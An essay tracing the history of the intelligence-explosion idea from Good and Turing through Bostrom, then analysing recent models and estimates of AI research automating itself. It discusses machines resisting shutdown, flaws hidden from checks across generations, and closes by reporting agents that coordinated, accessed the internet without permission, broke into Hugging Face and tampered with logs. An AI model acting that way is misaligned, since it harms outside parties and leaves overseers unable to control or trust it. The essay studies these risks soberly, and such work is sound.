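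He thought this could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings," he wrote. He expected little warning, since a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was near a "critical size". He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or from about 1972 to 1988.

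The better-known version is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

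Gizmodo calls this a "simple and elegant proof", but the last step doesn't follow. Suppose that the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor 110, the next 115 and the next 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as step 3 requires, yet no machine ever reaches 120. An explosion requires the gains to stay large enough from one round to the next, and Good gave no reason to expect that. (Human intelligence would already be far behind at step 1, by definition.)

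Good did comment on how a machine might reach step 1. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, again without offering evidence, that if such a machine was possible, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent.

### Docile machines and megakeynes

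Good concluded from the explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is slightly circular, because a machine that gives honest advice about its own control is already under some control. It makes more sense as a plan for later machines, because a trustworthy first machine could help people control successors they couldn't understand by themselves. But the plan doesn't explain how to make the first machine docile, and Wiener had argued in 1960 that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

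Good wanted the explosion despite the risk. He opened the 1965 article by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He estimated the machine's value by taking another writer's valuation of the economist John Maynard Keynes, at least £100,000 million, and multiplying it by a million to get a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million. That is a billionth of a megakeynes, so by these figures even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify the investment.

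This calculation leaves out the possible loss. Good admitted that the machine's value could be positive or negative, since the human race might become "redundant". If a good outcome would gain a megakeynes and a bad one would lose as much, the price of the machine hardly matters, and the decision depends on which outcome is more likely.

He also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He didn't think this obstacle was serious, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. But the story raises a difficulty for the view of self-improvement as a simple feedback loop, because, unlike a microphone that howls from feedback, a machine with goals may decide whether the loop runs.

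### A cybernetician who didn't mention positive feedback

Good had excellent opportunities to learn about runaway feedback. Archives Hub records that he was a member of the Ratio Club, a dining club for discussing cybernetics that the neurologist John Bates founded in London in 1949. Its 21 members met regularly until 1955, with a reunion in 1958. According to Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club*, Bates wanted people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and he banned professors so that the younger members could argue freely. Their *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* reports that McCulloch gave the opening talk at the first meeting. W. Ross Ashby was a founding member, and Archives Hub records that Alan Turing joined after the first meeting.

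The members knew about positive feedback. One of them, the astrophysicist Thomas Gold, had used it in 1948 to explain how the inner ear works. But as Husbands and Holland point out, the club was mainly interested in brains and in machines that resembled them, while the American movement had spread into the social sciences through Mead, Bateson and others. The club's members were therefore more likely to discuss nerve cells than arms races.

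The references in Good's two papers fit this picture. In 1959 Good cited Ashby, McCulloch and Pitts, and von Neumann, and mentioned something Wiener had told him about who first thought of modelling idealised nerve cells. In 1965 he cited six other members of the Ratio Club, a paper on semantic information from the proceedings of the last Macy conference, and a chapter on random networks in a book that von Foerster had co-edited. So he was reading cybernetics for help with meaning, memory and nerve nets.

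Good cited nothing by Richardson, Bateson or Maruyama in either paper. *The Second Cybernetics* appeared in 1963, too late for Maruyama to have been a source, and von Foerster's doomsday forecast came out in November 1960, almost two years after the IBM lecture. Richardson and Bateson wrote early enough to be sources, but nothing in Good's argument suggests that he was thinking of either.

The phrase "positive feedback" doesn't appear in the 1965 article, though the idea does. Good supposed that thoughts correspond to large assemblies of nerve cells that excite each other. Without inhibition, an assembly would spread until it filled the whole cortex. He therefore proposed a "negative feedback mechanism", in which a central region of the brain sends out more inhibition as the cortex becomes more active, and he called the system it controls a "cerebral atomic reactor". Good thus described a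 runaway process and how it is damped, but he never applied the same analysis to the intelligence explosion.

Good gave three references for the intelligence explosion itself, all to his own work. The oldest is a 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree, a British computing pioneer. If the review already contained the idea, as the citation implies, Good had it within a year or so of an article by his old colleague Turing.

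### Turing's atomic pile

Turing (1950) answered Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On her view, a person injects an idea into the machine, which responds and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance can keep growing until it destroys the pile.

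Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea given to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion were supercritical and might turn a single idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him definitely subcritical. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

The average number of ideas a mind produces in reply to each idea it receives is a loop gain, and the chain of ideas grows if that number is above 1. Turing was discussing ideas that lead to more ideas in a mind that stays the same. In Good's version, though, the ideas are designs for better minds, so the gain itself may change as the process continues.

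Later in the article, Turing came close to that version. He proposed building a simple "child machine", testing how well it learns and then trying another, as evolution does. He expected this to be faster than natural selection, because an intelligent experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix. Turing's experimenter was human, but if a machine takes over that job, the result is Good's loop. He also described his comparison with the pile as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

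Turing went further in a talk around 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long, partly because they could improve their thinking by talking to each other, and he thought they would probably take control at some stage. His stated source for this prediction was Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a writer warns that machines are evolving faster than people.

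Good and Turing had worked together at Bletchley Park during the war and belonged to the same club afterwards. They probably discussed the subject, but Good didn't cite Turing in either paper. Their texts do share the language of reactors.

### Von Neumann's critical size

John von Neumann used the same language for machines that build machines. He lectured on them in Pasadena in September 1948 and in Illinois in December 1949. A machine tool is usually more complicated than what it makes, but living things show that offspring need not be simpler than their parents. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could also build machines no simpler than itself.

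His solution has three parts. A constructor, A, can build any machine from a written description. A copier, B, duplicates the description. A controller, C, makes A build the machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine. If this combination contains a description of A + B + C, it reproduces itself. If the description is of A + B + C + F, where F is some additional device, the combination builds a machine more complicated than itself.

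In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann said that machines below a "critical size" of complexity can produce only simpler machines. Above that size, production can become "explosive", with each machine making others more complex and more capable than itself.

These are the words Good used in 1958. He can't have taken them from the printed Illinois lectures, which came out only in 1966. The Pasadena lecture appeared in 1951 and describes the threshold, so he may have known the idea from there or from conversation. But the von Neumann paper Good cited was about how to get reliable results from unreliable parts, which is a different problem.

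The two explosions also differ in an important way, because von Neumann's machine doesn't invent the design for F. Once it has built a successor with F, that successor builds another with F, and complexity stops growing unless somebody adds to the description or a copying error happens to improve it. In 1952 McCulloch suggested that such a machine could also learn, and so make others better adapted to its environment. This is the closest any of the American cyberneticians came to Good's argument. Good added the idea that the machines' ability to design would itself improve.

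### Was it the bomb?

The nuclear chain reaction is the obvious alternative to cybernetics as the source of the idea. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of it in 1933, fifteen years before Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942. After August 1945, most educated people knew that a lump of material could be harmless below a certain size and explode above it. Von Neumann had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. He, Turing and Good all used nuclear terms when they wrote about thought or machines, and none of them compared the process with a governor built backwards or an arms race.

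The word "explosion" could have come from elsewhere, since people were also beginning to talk of a population explosion. "Critical size" is harder to explain without reactors. A reactor is a positive feedback loop by the definition engineers use, and its loop gain is its multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. So Good could have got the idea of runaway positive feedback from the bomb rather than from cybernetics.

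### Ashby's amplifier

Of the cybernetics papers, Ashby's essay *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) has the title most suggestive of an intelligence explosion. Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many, and that a small amount of selection by a person can control a much larger amount by a machine, just as a light touch on a lever can control a crane. So a person would only need to specify what counts as a solution, and a machine could search for one that the person would never have found.

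If a person can check 10 designs a day and a machine can check 10 million, the machine increases the person's power of selection a millionfold. But this amplification happens in a single stage, because the amplifier doesn't have to design a better amplifier. The search also stops when a design passes the test, much as a thermostat turns off the heating at 20 degrees, so Ashby's scheme is closer to negative feedback than to runaway. Its danger is that a person who specifies the wrong test will get what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as in the story of the monkey's paw that Wiener used.

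Good very likely knew Ashby's essay. It appeared in *Automata Studies*, which also contained the von Neumann paper that Good cited in 1959, and in 1965 Good cited the chapter right after Ashby's. Yet the only work of Ashby's he cited was a different book, for a different point, that many kinds of machine might behave intelligently if they have enough connections. If Good already had the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1951, Ashby's essay also came too late to be its origin.

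Turing and Ashby had been in touch since November 1946, when, according to ashby.info, Turing advised Ashby to do his experiments on the planned ACE computer instead of building a special machine. Ashby still built the machine, the Homeostat, which was designed to restore its own stability.

### Science fiction came first

Good himself pointed to science fiction. He found it curious that people so seldom made his point about the last invention "outside of science fiction", and added that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. He named no stories, but some had already described machines building better machines. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), intelligent machines at war with invaders from space design more powerful successors, which outlive humanity. In Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956), each computer in a series peacefully gathers data for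 a million years or more until it has enough to build a better one.

Campbell wrote before cybernetics existed and before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Anyone who believed that machines could think, and knew that people design machines, could infer that thinking machines could design them too. Several people may have had the idea independently, so there is less need to look for a scientific source for Good's version.

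| Possible source of Good's explosion | Evidence | Best label |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson and Bateson | early enough, but Good cites neither | independent parallel |
| Von Foerster's forecast and Maruyama | both later than Good's lecture | independent parallel |
| Turing's pile | colleagues and fellow club members, both using reactor terms | shared vocabulary, with borrowing quite possible |
| Von Neumann's threshold | "critical size" and "explosive"; Good cites other work by him | shared vocabulary |
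| Ashby's amplifier | same club; Good cites other work by him | independent parallel |
| Science fiction | Good says the point was familiar there | nearest to a documented borrowing, though he names no story |

Through cybernetics, I. J. Good gained colleagues, a theory of the brain and confidence that machines could think, but there is no solid evidence that he also got the idea of a runaway feedback loop from it.

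### From a singularity to a runaway

The later history is much easier to trace because the writers quote one another. In an obituary of von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down, often by going to infinity, as von Foerster's population formula does in 2026. Ulam did not mention machines that design machines.

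Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Ulam's word with Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and quoted both men. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He described the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", so the cyberneticians' word had arrived, though thirty-five years after the idea. (Strictly, exponential growth never reaches a singularity.)

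Vinge also thought that Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Good eventually became pessimistic too. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he wrote in 1998 that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should perhaps be "extinction", because international competition would make people unable to prevent the machines from taking over. That competition is the kind of loop Richardson had described, and it had played no part in the paper's argument.

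One writer, the British philosopher Nick Land, did take the idea of a runaway directly from cybernetics. In *Circuitries* (1992), he accused Wiener of propaganda against positive feedback and welcomed technology's escape from human control, which he thought Wiener's science of stability was meant to prevent.

### How the loop met the argument about goals

A runaway in intelligence is not obviously a disaster. If the machines' goals match people's, it would be the Utopia that Good hoped for. In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who later co-founded a research institute on the subject, wanted to bring the singularity about as soon as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He later gave up that assumption about the machines' goals and became one of the best-known people warning about the same event, although his view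 of the feedback loop had barely changed.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky explained the loop with Fermi's pile, which had a multiplication factor of 1.0006. He wrote that there is a huge difference between an improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. At 0.9994 the total is about 1,670 improvements, and at 1.0006 there is no limit. This adds numbers to Turing's comparison and explains why progress might look slow for years and then become very fast.

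The idea of an intelligence explosion doesn't explain why the result would be bad. To explain that, Yudkowsky argued that human values are complicated, and that a machine won't acquire them just by becoming more intelligent. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagined asking a device to get your mother out of a burning building and as far away as possible. The device moves her by blowing up the building. The story works like the monkey's paw, without a feedback loop. His 2013 list of main theses separates the intelligence explosion from the claim that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal.

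The philosopher David Chalmers also separated the argument for an explosion from the question of the machines' goals in *The Singularity* (2010). He tightened Good's argument by adding a missing premise, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also listed what could defeat the argument, including diminishing returns and machines that aren't motivated to build successors. He then contrasted two philosophical views about goals, neither of which affects the speed of the explosion. If Hume was right, a highly intelligent system can have any goals at all, so its designers have to take great care over its values. If Kant was right that reason itself leads to morality, more intelligent machines might also behave better.

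Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, made the most systematic connection between positive feedback and the intelligence explosion in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a passage on Bookmate, Good "might have been the first to enunciate the essential aspects of this scenario". Bostrom expressed a system's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Once the system itself supplies most of that effort, each improvement increases the effort available for the next, creating positive feedback.

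Two claims about goals come later in the book. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second claim is that machines with very different final goals share some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would still have a reason to resist being switched off and to take materials that people need.

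Bostrom then put these ideas together. He argued that a fast explosion could put one project so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Because of orthogonality, we couldn't count on its machine to share our values, and because of the intermediate aims, even a harmless-sounding goal could set the machine against us. Good had combined a feedback loop with an aim in 1959, but he gave no reason to think that the right aim would be hard to supply, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky later tried to do.

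The two halves are partly connected. A machine's goals may give it a reason to start improving itself, because greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal. They may also give it a reason to hesitate if it can't be sure that its successor will share them. The harm also depends on how fast the machine improves. Wiener's manufacturer had six months to notice the unsold bottles. In Bostrom's fastest case, the explosion takes minutes, hours or days, and people have no time to discover that they gave the machine the wrong goal. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, the same mistake might take years to become dangerous, and rival projects would have time to catch up.

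## Does the loop model describe AI that improves AI?

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, so people can try to measure the process that Good could only imagine. Most of these people start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general, not from cybernetics. The equation still contains an amplifying effect and a damping effect, and its behaviour depends on which is stronger.

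### An equation for research

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning roughly how much a given amount of computing power can achieve with it, and let E be the effort that goes into research. Jones's equation is

dA/dt = cE^λ A^(1−β).

The constant c sets the speed, and λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number raises the pace by only 62 per cent, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29 per cent unless effort rises.

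Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what changes when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β),

with a new constant c. The table starts at A = 1 with c = 1 a year.

| Years | λ − β = −0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = 0.2 |
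|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The middle column shows exponential growth, and the right-hand column shows the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster fitted to population. The left-hand column shows that a loop too weak to run away could still change a great deal. Damping is stronger than amplification there, yet the software improves nineteenfold in four years. An arms race with a loop gain below 1 settles down, but here the software keeps improving and only its percentage growth rate falls, from 100 per cent a year at the start to 56 per cent after four years.

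### The gain of the loop

The ratio λ/β acts as the loop gain. If people do the research and their effort grows by 10 per cent a year, software growth settles at 10 × λ/β per cent a year, the rate at which the extra effort just makes up for harder problems. If AI does the research, 10 per cent more A means 10 per cent more effort, so each round of the loop multiplies the growth rate by λ/β. Growth of 10 per cent then falls to 8 per cent and 6.4 per cent in the next two rounds if the ratio is 0.8, but rises to 12 per cent and 14.4 per cent if it is 1.2.

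*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number" to make the same comparison between the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research. It points out that the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be fast while the number is below 1. The first row of the table shows why, since the three cases are still close together after a year. Today's fast progress is also weak evidence of a runaway, because the companies have been multiplying their staff and computers.

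Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw the process as a diagram of arrows, much as Maruyama drew his city. They give each arrow a strength, multiply the strengths along each loop and combine the loops. One extra loop runs through money, since better AI brings in revenue that pays for more computers. If the research loop contributes 0.6 and the economic loops another 0.5, the total passes 1 although the research loop would be too weak alone. The economic loops are slower, however, because someone has to build the computers. (For the distinction between levels and rates in such diagrams, they cite a 1986 article from the journal of system dynamics, the field Forrester founded, so a little of the older tradition did reach them.)

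### Estimating the ratio

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent later statement of that view. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

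Chan and colleagues take the ratio from estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three fields of AI. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. But the 90 per cent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

Averaging the central values gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Chan and colleagues make this conditional on the ratio staying the same and no other bottleneck appearing. The condition matters a lot because, if it held, the same series of doublings would reach infinity only two months later.

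The λ value of 1.40 is also suspicious. Jones's model normally assumes that λ is at most 1, since researchers get in each other's way, but a value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes research go 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of expert researchers, compared with the thousands of people at such companies now. If the workforce grew a thousandfold and λ were 1.40, research would go about 16,000 times as fast, and a year's progress would take half an hour. Chan and colleagues avoid this absurd result by starting the calculation at today's pace, and they warn that the model may not hold for such a large workforce.

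If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, the ratio is just below 1 and there is no acceleration.

Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Software and computing power also grew together, so some of the progress they credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. This is the same identification problem as in Richardson's budgets, and here it makes the ratio look too high. Other errors make it look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and a smarter researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

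### Has the loop reached the threshold?

Because AI doesn't yet do all the research, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return to research, λ/β, by how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI and by how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. The product has to exceed 1 for AI to keep accelerating its own progress without more people or computers.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On that scale, they estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model scoring one point higher would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. One point is the gap between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

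Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The researchers also think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

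This is a reasonable reading, but uncertainty in the estimates could overturn it. The efficiency of algorithms and the supply of staff and computers each roughly tripled every year, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return of 1. But estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithms range from 1.5 to 10 times. At 2.5 times, each point would have to add 18 per cent to productivity to reach the threshold. At 10 times, 7 per cent would be enough, so the estimated 9 per cent would already be above it.

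An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first 10 points made researchers 30 per cent faster and the last 6 brought them to four times their original speed, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the last 6 would have added about 21 per cent each.

A second method in the same paper gives a more sceptical answer. If a company spends its money sensibly, the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers reflects how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that share by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which expresses how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies. If the number is 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take up just over half of all research spending to reach the threshold. If it is 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't be enough. But that range comes from a 2023 study, and no company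 publishes the share.

Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the paper, discuss it in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the companies report

Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. It also says AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues rightly cite both figures as evidence of rapid automation, but the figures come from the company itself and measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the field advances.

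AI's share of research work can differ a lot from how much it speeds research up. If AI took over 26 per cent of the work without needing any human time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Anthropic measured research skill more closely by comparing its models with its researchers at choosing what to do next. The newest model beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models.

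Willison (2026), a software developer, describes an OpenAI chart in which the daily cost of AI for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The increase suggests that researchers find the systems useful, since they keep using them. It would also raise the spending share in Cunningham's second method, but the chart doesn't show the company's other spending.

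Outside the companies, the results look more modest. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR let six AI models work on an already highly optimised version and spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, AI agents had made only small contributions so far. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement, so the agents had a hard task.

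*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think such agents take only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a company that starts using them will see a burst of improvements, then a slowdown when the easy ones are gone. Someone who measured the loop during the burst would overestimate its long-term gain.

### What could slow it down

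Limited computing power is probably the most important brake. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million artificial researchers would still have to share the same computers. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

How much this matters depends on the size of the experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might improve those predictions. Whitfill and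 Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, but their findings were inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be of any use. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals computing power, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. Capability saturates, as the amplifier's output does when a loudspeaker howls. Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard ceiling, but past ones tended to help more at large scale than at small scale.

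Work that AI can't improve has a similar effect. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes only one of them cheaper. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, and a hundredfold improvement to $50.5 million. Total efficiency can at most double until AI also improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will be better at some parts of the job than others.

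Data could run short too. In mathematics and coding, a system can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, but in biology it may have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment.

### How long does one round take?

Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, and Ord argues that this delay changes the mathematics. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel between them. We can ignore steps that short for most purposes, but the steps in AI research may last months, so a mathematical model in which every improvement takes effect instantly will exaggerate the growth.

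The next table again uses λ − β = 0.2, the case that reached infinity in year five. In the last two columns, each generation of software does research at a fixed pace until its successor replaces it.

| Years | Improvement takes effect at once | New generation every three months | New generation every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 3,125 | about 200 | 26 |
| 5 | infinite | about 2,400 | 76 |

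With a fixed delay, A never reaches infinity at a finite date, however strong the feedback, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. A could do so only if the rounds kept getting shorter, with no lower limit on their length. Ord thinks this very unlikely, though better AI could certainly shorten the rounds for a while. He finds it plausible that growth would first speed up as machines replaced people, then continue at a faster but steady percentage rate, and finally level off.

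This makes the extreme forecasts less believable, but the process would still be fast. Software that improved 2,400-fold in five years would leave very little time to adapt. Ord suggests that companies report how long each round takes, which could show that the loop was speeding up before its results did.

### Which quantity would explode?

Strictly speaking, Ord's equation describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence. If A means efficiency, doubling it gives a company twice as many artificial researchers, each as clever as before. Improvements in intelligence might speed up the process further, but there is no agreed scale for measuring them. The same progress may look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another.

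Some measures can even reach infinity harmlessly. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the share of tasks done correctly only rises from 99 to 99.9 to 100 per cent. A perfect record on those tasks would not make the system good at anything else.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop can speed up with only the narrow abilities, so AI might improve very quickly at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check. That would give society more time in most areas, but not in computer security, where the narrow abilities are themselves dangerous.

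### Lower gain or lower speed?

Treating AI research as a feedback loop helps distinguish similar-sounding remedies, some of which slow the runaway while others end it. As in the arms race, halving c only slows it. With λ − β = 0.2, the date at which the model reaches infinity moves from year five to year ten. The runaway ends only if the exponent falls, for instance because computing power becomes scarce.

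Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far AI capabilities may increase in a given period. If the limit were a doubling every year, the curve would become exponential once it reached that rate, even if λ − β stayed at 0.2. The limit would provide the damping that the loop lacks. It would require a reliable measure of capability and a way to enforce the limit on every leading company. Otherwise, a company would gain an advantage over its competitors by breaking it.

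### A fast loop with unknown aims

Nothing in A represents what a system is trying to do, so the equation leaves open the question of goals, which Yudkowsky and Chalmers kept separate from the explosion. But the loop can pass on flaws as well as ability. Both Ord and Chan and colleagues warn that a system with harmful aims might corrupt the successors it helps to build. Such flaws would have their own gain. If each generation's checks removed half of the flaws it inherited, the flaws would fade even while ability grew quickly. They could persist or spread, even while ability grew slowly, if systems learned to hide them from the checks. Estimates of λ/β do not measure this second gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would matter much more if they could fully build their own successors.

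In July 2026, AI agents caused serious harm without improving themselves. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 of them a set of computer-security tests to complete, each in isolation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents co-ordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Effective isolation might have stopped them that week, but a lower loop gain in AI research would not have.
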